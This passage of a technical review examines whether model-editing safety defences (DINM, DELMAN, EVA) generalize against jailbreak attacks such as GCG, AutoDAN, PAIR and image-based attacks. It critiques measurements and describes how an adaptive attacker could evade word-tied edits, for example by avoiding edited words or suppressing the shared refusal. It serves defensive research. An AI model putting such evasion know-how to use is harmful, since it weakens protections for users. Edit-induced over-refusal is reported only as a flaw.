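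To test this on Mistral-7B-v0.1, they trained a linear probe on online comments labelled for toxicity. They measured the toxicity of the edited layer's output matrix as the average cosine similarity between its columns and the probe, and also measured how much the keys reaching that matrix had shifted. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, shifted the keys but hardly changed the matrix's toxicity. DINM reduced the toxicity by 2.72% and did not shift the keys.

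DINM freezes the weights that compute the keys, all of which come before the edited matrix, so the same prompt must produce the same keys before and after the edit. The lack of a shift in the keys is therefore not evidence of erasure.

The edit reduced toxicity by 2.72% on the team's own measure, so more than 97% remained in a model that now gave safe responses to over 90% of unfamiliar attacks (with help from the suffix). A small weight change can have a large effect on the output, but if most of the toxic content is still there, the edit has mainly overridden it. The probe is also a poor match for the task, because it was trained on abusive comments, and calm instructions for selling stolen art need not contain any abuse. Making the same kind of edit with a harmless prompt would show whether the measured toxicity falls anyway. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the mechanism hypothetical.

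The DINM paper's account of DPO also has problems. It drew on earlier research for the idea that DPO works by suppressing toxic neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested this idea by setting only those neurons in the original models to their activity levels after DPO. This accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect must come from elsewhere.

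Edits to facts don't seem to erase much either. The usual methods are ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for storing a new value for a subject's key, and MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), the original answer was still among the ten most likely next tokens in 46% of cases after editing. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) traces the success of ROME and MEMIT edits to excessive attention and concludes that the edits suppress old facts without changing them. These methods differ from DINM, but the results show that a successful edit does not imply that the old content is gone.

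### Overfitting in factual edits

Factual edits allow a cleaner test of what an edit attaches to, because every test question has a known answer. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this called EVOKE. In one example, an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. EVOKE first checks whether the model gives the new answer to the original question and to rephrased versions. It also includes questions to which "Steve Jobs" is the wrong answer: when Microsoft was founded (same subject), who founded Amazon (same relation), and which university the founder of Microsoft attended (a further step of reasoning). A fourth test places the new fact just before an unrelated question. Zhang and colleagues call it overfitting when the edited answer becomes unusually likely on these questions.

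On GPT-J, an older open model, ROME succeeded on 99.27% of rephrased questions. But it had tied the new answer to the subject's name, whose key it edits. On other questions about the same subject, the average probability of the edited answer rose from 0.63% to 54.15%. On questions about the same relation but other subjects, it rose only from 0.31% to 2.51%. Ordinary fine-tuning overfitted to both the subject and the relation, with average probabilities of 37.5% on the first kind of question and 56.46% on the second.

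Rephrasing could not reveal the problem, since every rephrased question still contained the name. SafeEdit's test of a new question in the wrapper used for the edit has the same weakness, because it keeps the part of the prompt that the refusal may be attached to.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Learn the Inference, makes the new answer likely and also trains the edited model to resemble the unedited model when that model has the new fact in its prompt. It matches both the subject's internal representation and the next-word probabilities. Added to ROME on GPT-J, it cut the edited answer's probability on same-subject questions from 54.15% to 10.18%, but lowered performance on rephrased questions by three points. Even so, the correct answer was more likely than the edited one in only 28% of the same-subject cases, compared with 80% before editing.

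Later work found the same problem in newer models. Ye and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B with MEMIT, and in 70 to 75% of cases the models ranked the edited answer above the correct one on other questions about the subject. They then lowered the learning rate used to find the new value from 0.5 to 0.01. With this change alone, MEMIT beat Learn the Inference on every measure on Llama, although the original rate had satisfied the edit's objective just as well. Like DINM's padding, the learning rate had a large effect on transfer, though nobody had chosen it for that purpose.

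Requiring a higher probability for the edited answer can help an edit generalize, but it can also change more of the model's other answers. When *KLOD* (2026) required the edited answer to be practically certain, its generalization score rose from 47 to 62, but its score for leaving other answers unchanged fell from 45 to 19.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods with negation. For example, they edited a model to give English as someone's mother tongue, then had it complete a statement about what that person's mother tongue is *not*. On one common dataset, edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct still gave the edited answer in 67 to 77% of cases. On another they did so in only 4 to 8%, so the failure is less general than the paper suggests. Unedited language models can also mishandle negation. Stronger evidence comes from another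 test, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, edited with MEMIT, produced the new fact 93.4% of the time but correctly judged a statement of that fact to be true only 37.3% of the time.

### How far facts can stand in for refusals

The factual experiments support the general account that an edit can succeed on its own prompt by attaching to one part of it, but we can't tell from them which part of a harmful prompt an edit will attach to. ROME and MEMIT need a subject whose key they can edit, and a wrapped request often has no single subject. For this reason, Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not run them on SafeEdit. Dong and colleagues also consider them unsuitable for the task, as does *Adaptive Detoxification*.

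The two kinds of edit also differ in what counts as a mistake. "Steve Jobs" is the wrong answer to most questions about Microsoft, whereas a refusal is the right response to every harmful question. An edit that made its target likely everywhere would therefore score very badly on EVOKE and very well on SafeEdit's safety tests. There are signs of this in DINM, where edited models refused to say which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the edited example. Some of the generalization measured on SafeEdit may therefore be overfitting by EVOKE's standard.

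Ye and colleagues also report a more hopeful result. They asked edited models questions that need a further step of reasoning, using an ordinary chat format. Llama-3.1-8B edited with ROME scored 55 out of 100 for factual accuracy, against 3.4 before editing, so it could recall the new fact and reason from it. This result probably applies only to facts, because a safety edit made from one refusal gives the model no new fact to reason from.

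### Adding more prompts

Fewer rules should fit a larger edit set if the added prompts distinguish between those rules. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding rephrasings of the same fact made MEMIT's overfitting worse, while adding other facts about the same subject reduced it. For a safety edit, the closest equivalent to adding other facts would be to add harmless questions in the edited wrapper, with normal answers as the targets.

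*Adaptive Detoxification* gives some evidence that training on varied prompts helps. Its method, ToxEdit, keeps the original matrix alongside an edited copy, and a classifier trained on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts chooses between them. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, 98.96% of responses were safe when the edited question appeared in a new wrapper. When the researchers removed wrapped prompts from the classifier's training data, the figure fell to 75.88%, so much of the protection against new wrappers came from examples of other wrappers. But because ToxEdit needs thousands of prompts, it lacks the main advantage of editing from a single prompt.

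Making more one-prompt edits to the same model does not reliably reduce failures. Dong and colleagues used DINM to edit a model on ten harmful prompts, one after another, and tested all ten after each edit. They counted both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures. Failures fell steadily only on Llama2-7B. Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became increasingly repetitive. Ministral-8B did not, but its edits interfered with one another and unsafe responses increased.

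## Edits tied to harmful words, tested on other datasets and kinds of harm

DELMAN, a 2025 method, ties a refusal to individual harmful words. Wang, Weng and colleagues computed the edit from 200 plain harmful questions without jailbreak wrappers, so the refusal could not depend on a particular wrapper, and every wrapper in their tests was new. On Vicuna-7B, the edit cut the average success rate of three automated attacks from 83% to 6% on datasets that the team had not used for editing.

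This is good evidence that a safety edit can carry over to new questions and new wrappers at once. But in a control experiment in the same paper, editing the third-to-last word of each question instead of the harmful word reduced attack success almost as much and made the model clearly worse at ordinary conversation.

### How DELMAN ties a refusal to a word

The edit set consists of 200 questions from HarmBench. GPT-4 picks out the word or phrase that makes each question harmful, such as "bomb". It then writes five sentences of 15 to 30 words that contain the word, under instructions to keep them harmless. DELMAN runs the model to be edited on these sentences and averages the five keys at the word's position into one key, $k$. Averaging should keep the word's contribution to the key and remove most of the contribution of any particular sentence.

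Next, the method searches for a value vector $v^*$ that makes the model answer the harmful question with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." All 200 questions share this one refusal. The loss also has a second term, which penalises any change in the model's answer to "What is [word]?", so that the edited model can still explain what a bomb is:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\,[L_{safe} + \lambda L_{utility}], \qquad \lambda = 0.0625$$

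DELMAN's search takes 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.5. Ye and colleagues found that factual edits overfitted at this rate, so a lower rate might also change how far DELMAN's edits carry over.

The last step writes all the pairs into the model at once. Put the edited keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the desired values as the columns of $V$. The matrix $R = V - WK$ then holds the correction that each key needs, and the new weights are

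$$W' = W + RK^{T}(C + KK^{T})^{-1}$$

As in Meng and colleagues' method, $C$ records which keys are common in Wikipedia text. DELMAN applies the full correction at layer 8 and half of it at layer 7. It takes its choice of layers from MEMIT rather than searching for layers connected with harm. Wang, Qiu and colleagues report in *EVA* that computing the whole edit for Vicuna-7B took 0.4 hours on one graphics card.

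### What the edit does to a word outside the edit set

The formula makes it possible to work out how much a new word is affected. Take the simplest case, with one edited key $k$ and one correction $r = v^* - Wk$. A standard identity for inverting a matrix of this form (the Sherman–Morrison formula) gives

$$k^{T}(C + kk^{T})^{-1} = \frac{k^{T}C^{-1}}{1 + k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

Multiplying the new weights by an unseen key $k'$ then gives

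$$W'k' = Wk' + t(k')\,r, \qquad t(k') = \frac{k^{T}C^{-1}k'}{1 + k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

The fraction $t(k')$ is the share of the correction that the unseen key receives. It differs from the share in Meng and colleagues' method only by the 1 in the denominator, so even the edited key receives slightly less than the full correction. Wang, Weng and colleagues present the edit as storing the new value exactly, but Wang, Qiu and colleagues note that the closed form stores it only approximately.

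Suppose, for example, that $C$ is the identity matrix and that the edited key and an unseen key both have length 3. Then $k^{T}k = 9$, and the edited key receives $9/10 = 0.90$ of the correction. The unseen key receives $7.2/10 = 0.72$ if its cosine similarity to the edited key is 0.8, but 0.09 if the similarity is 0.1. A close synonym could therefore get most of the refusal and an unrelated word almost none. A larger $C$ weakens the edit for every key. If $C$ were ten times the identity, the edited key itself would receive 0.47 of the correction.

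But when many words are edited, weak overlaps can add up. Suppose ten edited keys of length 3 are at right angles to one another, and an unseen key of the same length has a cosine of 0.1 with each. The unseen key receives 9% of each correction. If all ten corrections point in the same direction, the total is 90% of a full correction, as much as the edited key received in the first example. An edit to 200 words could therefore affect a word that isn't very similar to any of them.

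The shared refusal makes this more likely because every correction pushes the model towards the same sentence. In EVA's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one type of attack succeeded in 54.5% of cases on average before editing. The rate fell to 0.75% after an edit with a single fixed refusal as the target, but only to 21.25% when each question had its own detailed refusal. Wang, Qiu and colleagues suggest that one target gives a more consistent training signal and that a small edit cannot store many different responses. The same result would occur if corrections added up when they agreed and partly cancelled when they differed.

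The same arithmetic applies to harmless words. The matrix $C$ gives some protection because it reduces the edit's effect in directions common in ordinary text, but it doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless uses of a word.

### Attack success on three other datasets

Wang, Weng and colleagues tested the edited models on 200 questions from HarmBench and 100 from each of three datasets that they had not used for editing: AdvBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct.

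Three automated attacks disguised the questions. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a string of text to add after the question. AutoDAN evolves readable wrappers with a genetic algorithm. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request repeatedly and uses the target's replies as feedback. All three were fixed attacks. (When Wang, Qiu and colleagues later rebuilt them against the edited models, they succeeded somewhat more often on some models.)

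The table gives attack success rates before and after the edit, in percent.

| Model and dataset | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B, HarmBench (edited) | 92 → 11 | 69 → 4 | 80 → 10 |
| Vicuna-7B, AdvBench | 89 → 2 | 78 → 2 | 75 → 5 |
| Vicuna-7B, JailbreakBench | 89 → 17 | 73 → 8 | 77 → 11 |
| Vicuna-7B, MaliciousInstruct | 94 → 1 | 83 → 5 | 86 → 5 |
| Llama2-7B, HarmBench (edited) | 42 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
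| Llama2-7B, AdvBench | 39 → 0 | 19 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Llama2-7B, JailbreakBench | 46 → 0 | 27 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
| Llama2-7B, MaliciousInstruct | 45 → 1 | 30 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

On Vicuna, DELMAN's edit worked about as well on the three new datasets (6% on average) as on the questions used to make it (8%). FT-L and DINM lost much of their effect on LLaMA2 when the wrapper changed, whereas DELMAN's edit did not depend on a wrapper.

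On the edited Llama2, only one attack out of 900 succeeded on the new datasets. But PAIR had succeeded in only five of its 300 attempts before editing, so its scores afterward are almost no evidence of the edit's effect. Zero successes in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues ran the same tests on three more models. Averaged over the three new datasets and three attacks, attack success fell from 87% to 9% on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, from 32% to 0.3% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 64% to 1% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their results for Vicuna and Llama2 are the same as DELMAN's, so they don't count as a replication. Most safety edits have not been shown to produce large reductions on as many as five models, though all of these results come from one group.

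### LED's high score on JailbreakBench

Wang, Weng and colleagues compared DELMAN with LED, an edit that trains several early and middle layers until the model's late layers favour a refusal. LED did better on the dataset used for the edits, where GCG attacks on Vicuna succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 11% for DELMAN. On JailbreakBench, the success rate was 34% for LED and 17% for DELMAN. The team concluded that LED fails to generalize to unseen datasets.

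Sampling error can't explain this difference. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 prompts, the 95% margin is about 9 points for LED's 34% and 7 points for DELMAN's 17%. The 17-point gap between them has a margin of about 12 points if we treat the two results as independent. LED's rise from 3% to 34% is also far outside the margin. DELMAN's rise from 11% to 17% is within it, so we can't conclude that DELMAN did worse on JailbreakBench than on HarmBench. These margins account only for the choice of prompts, and a second training run or a new attack search could add more variation.

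Still, the conclusion about LED rests on one result. In the other eight combinations of new dataset and attack on Vicuna, the attack success rate with LED was between 5% and 10%, and LED did as well as DELMAN or better against PAIR. On Llama2, the attack success rate with LED never exceeded 8%.

The comparison may also be unfair to LED, because the DELMAN team tested its own reimplementation of LED. The team wrote that no official code was available, although the original paper links to a public repository. The reimplementation reduced Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of ten, from 6.77 to 3.70. The original paper, *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, reports a much smaller loss on Mistral-7B, from 7.26 to 7.08. Differences between the models could explain some of the gap, but the size of Vicuna's drop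 suggests that the reimplementation damaged the model in a way that the original did not.

LED transferred well in its original tests. Its developers trained it on 200 harmful prompts from a 2023 competition and tested it on attacks built from AdvBench, which had no prompts similar to those used in training. On Mistral-7B, the success rates of five types of attack fell from 85–100% to 8–13%. On Llama2-7B, none of the five rates exceeded 1% after the edit.

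Those tests also support DELMAN's use of early layers. Using LED to edit only layer 4 of Mistral-7B cut PAIR's success rate from 85% to 12%, while editing only layer 26 cut it to just 78%.

### How different the datasets are

A new dataset tests transfer only if its questions are new, and these four datasets share sources. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) modelled its 200 standard questions on AdvBench and on the 2023 competition that supplied LED's prompts. DELMAN's edit set matches this group in size and categories of harm. The benchmark's rules forbid tuning a defence on its test questions. Only 100 questions are set aside for tuning, so an edit made from 200 must have used some of the test set. DELMAN's HarmBench scores are therefore not comparable with those of defences that followed the rule.

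Of the 100 questions in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), 27 come from HarmBench or the competition behind it, 18 come from AdvBench, and 55 are original. Up to 27 of the supposedly unseen questions may therefore have been in the edit set. If all 27 were, and GCG succeeded on them as often as on HarmBench overall, its success rate on the other 73 would be about 19% against DELMAN and 45% against LED.

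This makes it more surprising that JailbreakBench, which shares the most with the edit set, gave the worst results. Before editing, GCG succeeded on 89% of its questions, the same as on AdvBench, so they were not unusually easy to attack. The problem seems to be specific to defences built from HarmBench. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 200 questions also did worst on JailbreakBench among the new datasets, with GCG succeeding 32% of the time on Vicuna. SafeDecoding, which the team downloaded ready-made, let through only 3% of attacks.

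One possible reason is that JailbreakBench covers harms that HarmBench hardly touches. Two of its ten categories are tailored legal, economic or medical advice and high-risk government decisions. Such requests may contain no single word that looks harmful, so an edit like DELMAN's would have little to act on. The classifier may also be partly responsible. Chao and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier with human experts on 300 responses, including 100 harmless ones that resembled harmful ones. The classifier wrongly flagged 27% of the safe responses and missed 13% of the harmful ones. The zeros for Llama2 show that it rarely makes such mistakes on plain refusals, but borderline advice is harder to judge. A list of the 17 JailbreakBench prompts that still succeeded against DELMAN would help decide between these explanations.

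AdvBench has few exact copies of HarmBench questions. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper about a different kind of attack, compared 40 HarmBench questions with AdvBench using a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. The closest match for each question scored only 0.108 on average, and none scored above 0.50. But the sample included requests for copyrighted text, which have no counterpart in AdvBench or in DELMAN's edit set, so the real overlap is probably somewhat higher.

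Low similarity between whole questions is also weaker evidence that the test questions are new when an edit is tied to individual words. In the same comparison, 25 of the 40 HarmBench questions shared at least one content word with an AdvBench question. If DELMAN has edited that shared word, such as "bomb", the edit may take effect regardless of the rest of the question.

AdvBench is also repetitive. *LJ-Bench* (2026) reports that it has more than 20 questions about bombs, some nearly identical. With DELMAN, one edited word could determine the results for all of them, so they would amount to one test repeated many times. The 100 AdvBench prompts therefore provide less evidence than 100 independent tests, and the margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

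MaliciousInstruct is the most convincing of the three. It has ten questions on each of ten themes, and *SALSA* (2026) describes it as emphasising social engineering, personal manipulation and financial fraud, which AdvBench covers poorly. On Vicuna, DELMAN reduced attack success on MaliciousInstruct from 83–94% to 1–5%. Several of the dataset's themes, such as theft, cyberattacks and illegal drugs, also occur in HarmBench, and their vocabulary probably does too.

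### Transfer between six kinds of harm

Wang, Weng and colleagues also tested whether edits transfer between categories of harm in HarmBench. They made a separate edit from each of six categories: chemical and biological harm, cybercrime, harassment, misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. They then attacked each edited model with questions from all six, using GCG and AutoDAN, which gives a six-by-six grid of results for each attack.

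The team reports that editing with questions from one category reduced attack success in others "in many cases", but not all. For example, an edit made from questions about chemical and biological harm also protected Llama2-7B against general harm and misinformation. The 200 questions are split into six categories averaging 33 each, so one response changes a category's score by about three points. Before editing, AutoDAN had succeeded on only 23% of HarmBench questions, or about eight per category, which left little room to measure improvement.

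A second experiment on Llama2 is easier to interpret. The team made four edits in a row, each using one category from one of the four datasets, then repeated the experiment with a different selection of categories. GCG's average success rate across the four datasets fell from 43% to 3% with one selection and 4% with the other, even though most test questions came from categories the team had not edited. The highest remaining success rate was 10%, again on JailbreakBench. MT-Bench scores were 6.35 and 6.64, slightly better than the 6.31 after the full edit.

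Each of the four edits produced its largest improvement in its own category, and later edits did not undo earlier ones. However, this test of DELMAN stopped after four edits on one model, and some models deteriorated in Dong and colleagues' longer test of DINM. Wang, Weng and colleagues themselves call for a closer look at what happens over longer periods.

They attribute the transfer to harmful words having similar keys. They used principal component analysis to plot the keys of harmful words in Llama2-7B in two dimensions, and found that the keys of words from different categories and datasets overlapped substantially. According to the derivation above, similar keys would produce transfer.

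A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence of similarity, though, because two keys can share a position in the plot and still be nearly at right angles in the thousands of remaining dimensions. The plot also ignores $C$, which changes how much each direction counts. The team could have calculated $t(k')$, the quantity that matters, for every pair of words and compared it with the results of the six-by-six test.

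It also isn't clear that the keys overlap because the words are harmful. A separate plot shows that harmful words differ from ordinary ones, but the ordinary words came from a fixed position in the question, where words like "a" and "for" are probably common. Harmful words are mostly nouns and verbs, so the difference may be grammatical. Comparing "bomb" with "lamp" would be a better test than comparing it with "the". Geva and colleagues also found that keys in lower layers mostly respond to shallow patterns, which is another reason for caution because DELMAN edits layers 7 and 8 of 32.

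### Editing ordinary words

Wang, Weng and colleagues tested directly whether the edit needs harmful words. In their ordinary-word control, they ran DELMAN on Llama2-7B with the third-to-last word of each question in place of the harmful one. Wang, Qiu and colleagues later had different language models pick the words. The table shows both experiments, with the attack success of GCG averaged over the four datasets.

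| Words edited in Llama2-7B | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (unedited model) | 43.0 | 6.89 |
| Chosen by GPT-4 or GPT-4o | 0.25 | 6.31 |
| Chosen by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.5 | 6.12 |
| Chosen by Llama2-7B-chat | 1.75 | 5.39 |
| Third-to-last word | 1.5 | 5.09 |

Editing the third-to-last word reduced attack success to 1% on three datasets and 3% on JailbreakBench, which differs from the harmful-word edit by only a few prompts. Editing words chosen by Llama2-7B-chat gave similar protection, though only 54.5% of them matched GPT-4o's choices. The choice of words had a much larger effect on MT-Bench, where editing the third-to-last word lowered the score by 1.80 points and editing GPT-4's choices lowered it by 0.58.

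Low attack success on new datasets, even at 1%, does not show that an edit responds specifically to harm. An edit that makes the model refuse whenever it meets common words would score just as well, because harmful questions contain common words too. Testing only on harmful prompts can't reveal this milder form of the "refuse everything" rule. Wang, Weng and colleagues conclude more narrowly that choosing harmful words is vital for keeping the model useful. The table supports that, but it also means that their main safety results provide little evidence about why the edit transfers.

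The control is imperfect. In a question like "how to forge a passport", the third-to-last word is "forge", which GPT-4 might well have picked as the harmful word. Some of the control's protection could come from such cases. The penalty that protects harmless uses also makes little sense for many ordinary words, since nobody asks "What is for?". This may have made the control more damaging than necessary. A better control would use harmless nouns and verbs and exclude any word that GPT-4 had chosen.

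MT-Bench is also an indirect measure of the problem. A lower score could come from refusals, repetition or generally poorer answers, and few MT-Bench questions are likely to contain words like "bomb". The team's seven other tasks, such as summarising conversations and solving school mathematics problems, have the same limitation. The harmful-word edit lowered Llama2's scores on most of them only slightly, so the model still works, but these scores don't show whether it answers innocent questions about dangerous subjects.

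In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues paired each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for a business plan for a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that have misused charitable donations. Wang, Weng and colleagues report results only for the harmful requests. If the edited model answered most of the harmless ones, that would be much better evidence that it had learned something about harm and not just about vocabulary.

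### Requests that avoid the edited words

One weakness of an edit tied to words is that the user can choose other words. Neither DELMAN nor EVA includes a test that deliberately leaves the edited words out.

GCG and AutoDAN add text around the question but generally leave the question itself, including the edited word, intact. PAIR comes closest to testing requests without the edited word, because it rewrites the request and may drop the word. Across all 500 prompts on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 8% of the time after the edit, about the same as GCG and slightly more than AutoDAN's 5%. If PAIR often avoided the edited words, and doing so defeated the edit, its success rate should have been higher. But PAIR produced these prompts against the unedited model, so nothing pushed it to avoid the edited words, and we don't know how often it did.

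Wang, Qiu and colleagues argue that every attack refers to a harmful concept, openly or implicitly, and that the model represents the concept in much the same way however the request is disguised. This is plausible for close synonyms, which could have similar keys and receive most of the correction, but less plausible for descriptions. Someone can ask about a bomb by describing what it does in ordinary words, none of which needs a key close to that of "bomb". The model may represent the intended meaning only in layers after the two that DELMAN edits.

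A direct test would replace each edited word with a synonym or a description, keep only the requests that the unedited model still understands and answers, and measure attack success on those. A simpler check, which needs no new attacks, would divide the existing results for AdvBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct by whether each prompt contains a word from the edit set, and report the two groups separately.

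## Attacks rebuilt against the edited model and requests placed in images

DELMAN's tests used only fixed attacks, not ones rebuilt against the edited model. *EVA* (May 2026), by Wang, Qiu and colleagues from the same group, reran the three attacks from scratch on each edited model. The new attacks succeeded 11 to 12% of the time on three of the five models, compared with 1 to 9% for the fixed attacks. On the two Llama models, success stayed near zero. The edit therefore kept most of its effect against new attacks of the same kind, but tests with fixed attacks had overstated that effect, especially on Qwen2.5-7B.

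EVA also extends the method to models that accept images. An edit made from text alone blocked many harmful requests placed in images, but on LLaVA-1.5-7B it had almost no effect on prompts that combined a harmful picture with harmful text inside the image.

### Why replayed attacks overstate protection

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical GCG search for an attack string takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step. The resulting string is fitted to the model's current weights, which a safety edit then changes. If the string fails on the edited model, the model may have learned to refuse the request however it is disguised. But the string may also just fit the new weights badly, and a new search could find one that works.

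It isn't clear how easily such strings stop working when a model changes. *Snare* (2026) fitted strings to models from three families and replayed them on versions with a small trained add-on, and none succeeded. But the add-on was itself a defence, so the strings may have failed because of its protection or simply because the model had changed. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, studied models fine-tuned for other tasks. Attacks fitted to the original model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than attacks fitted to unrelated models did, so changing the weights does not always make an old attack fail. For safety edits, a useful control would be to replay the attacks on a model with an equally large edit unrelated to safety. Neither DELMAN nor EVA includes this control.

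In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 attack strings for each of four models. They measured how each string moved the model's internal state along a "refusal direction", the average difference between its states on harmful and harmless prompts. Strings carried over to other prompts more often when they pushed the state strongly away from refusal, and when the prompt alone triggered refusal only weakly. If an edit makes harmful prompts trigger refusal more strongly, an old string may no longer push the state far enough, but an attacker can search for a new one that pushes it further.

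### The same attacks run on the edited models

Wang, Qiu and colleagues used all the same attack settings as for the unedited models. The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, across three attacks and four datasets, and the highest of the 12 results under adaptive attack.

| Model | Unedited | Edited, fixed attacks | Edited, adaptive attacks | Highest adaptive result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
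| Vicuna-7B | 82.1 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 86.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.4 | 1.2 | 11.3 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 23.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 |

The fixed attacks were most misleading on Qwen. They suggested that the edit had removed 98% of successful attacks, but after the attacks were rebuilt the figure was 82%. The highest result was for AutoDAN on Mistral with questions from MaliciousInstruct, where success rose from 12% to 28%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain it. (Before the edit, the same attack had succeeded 96% of the time.)

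The edit still transferred well to new questions. Adaptive attacks on questions from HarmBench, which supplied the edit set, succeeded 10 to 12% of the time on Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen. On the three datasets not used for editing, they succeeded 11 to 12% of the time on average. Results were worse than before on MaliciousInstruct, whose questions differ most from the edit set, with success rates on Vicuna rising from 1–5% to 9–14%.

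Some attacks succeeded less often after they were rebuilt. GCG's success rate on Mistral with MaliciousInstruct, for example, dropped from 14% to 3%. A real attacker could also try the old prompts, so access to the edited model should never make an attack less successful. The drop suggests the new search often missed prompts that would have worked. Taking the better of the old and new results in each of the 12 combinations raises Mistral's average from 12.2% to 13.3%.

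Averaging over attacks also understates the risk from someone who tries all three. On Qwen, the adaptive attacks succeeded on 22%, 23% and 8% of the MaliciousInstruct questions. The paper doesn't report how much these overlap, so at least one attack could have worked on anywhere from 23% to 53% of the questions.

### Stronger attackers

These attacks are adaptive only in that they ran on the edited model. Their budgets did not grow, and they were not adjusted to how EVA works. Nasr and colleagues argue that a convincing test needs an attacker who adapts the method to the defence and searches extensively. They attacked 12 defences this way and exceeded 90% success on most of them, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero. The 12 included Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to interrupt its own harmful internal states, but not EVA. In Wang, Qiu and colleagues'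 fixed tests on Vicuna, Circuit Breakers' average score was within a point of EVA's. A low score on fixed tests is therefore poor evidence of how EVA would fare against the stronger attacks.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks appears in more than one type of attack, and in large models as well as small ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that, against existing defences, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) rarely succeeded in fixed tests but succeeded up to 50% of the time when the attacks were adaptive. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found adaptive attacks far more effective than fixed ones on frontier models.

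An attacker who knew how EVA works could avoid the edited words or target the one refusal sentence that every edited key shares. That shared sentence accounts for much of the edit's strength, as it did on Llama-3.1-8B. On InternVL3.5-8B, which accepts images, attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time before editing, 16.3% after an edit with a refusal tailored to each question, and 4.0% after an edit with the single sentence. General ability scores differed by only about a point between the two edits, so the single sentence looks like the better choice against the attacks tested. But no one has tested EVA against a search designed to suppress that sentence.

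### A text edit tested on images

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns an image into vectors, a projector converts these into image tokens, and an ordinary language model processes the tokens along with the text. EVA changes only the language model. Image tokens also pass through the edited matrices, so an edit made from text could affect image tokens whose keys overlap with those of the edited words.

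Wang, Qiu and colleagues compared a text-only edit with the full EVA edit, which also uses keys from image tokens. For the text-only edit, images are an unseen attack style. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the unedited model, the text-only edit and the full edit, in that order.

| Where the harmful content is | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
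| Request written out in an image (FigStep, HarmBench) | 33 → 5 → 0 | 32 → 3 → 0 | 22 → 2 → 1 |
| Hidden in a scene, with innocent text (Hades, HarmBench) | 38 → 9 → 0 | 19 → 1 → 0 | 17 → 3 → 0 |
| Generated picture (MM-SafetyBench) | 13 → 9 → 3 | 11 → 4 → 1 | 14 → 5 → 3 |
| Words in an image (MM-SafetyBench) | 12 → 8 → 0 | 40 → 19 → 0 | 48 → 14 → 6 |
| Picture and words combined (MM-SafetyBench) | 37 → 33 → 13 | 51 → 22 → 0 | 48 → 9 → 3 |

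The text-only edit carried over to images, but unevenly. It blocked most FigStep and Hades attacks on all three models. On the combined prompts, it cut successful attacks by 81% on InternVL, 57% on Qwen and only 11% on LLaVA.

In these rows, the questions for FigStep and Hades came from HarmBench, as did the edit set, whereas MM-SafetyBench has its own questions. This could explain some of the difference between the rows, but not all of it, because on LLaVA the text-only edit also cut FigStep from 43% to 3% with questions from AdvBench.

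Another attack adds small, optimised changes to an image's pixels. On LLaVA, the text-only edit reduced the attack's success rate on HarmBench from 71% to 2%. But this attack leaves the harmful request in the text, where the edited word can trigger the refusal, so the result is not evidence that the edit transfers to images.

The full edit did better in every row, but some of its tests were closer to its edit set. The team built that set by generating a picture for each HarmBench question and joining it to an image of the harmful words. MM-SafetyBench's combined prompts have the same design, so the fall from 51% to 0% on Qwen is evidence that the edit works on new questions in a familiar type of image, not that it works on new types of image.

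### Why text edits reach some images and not others

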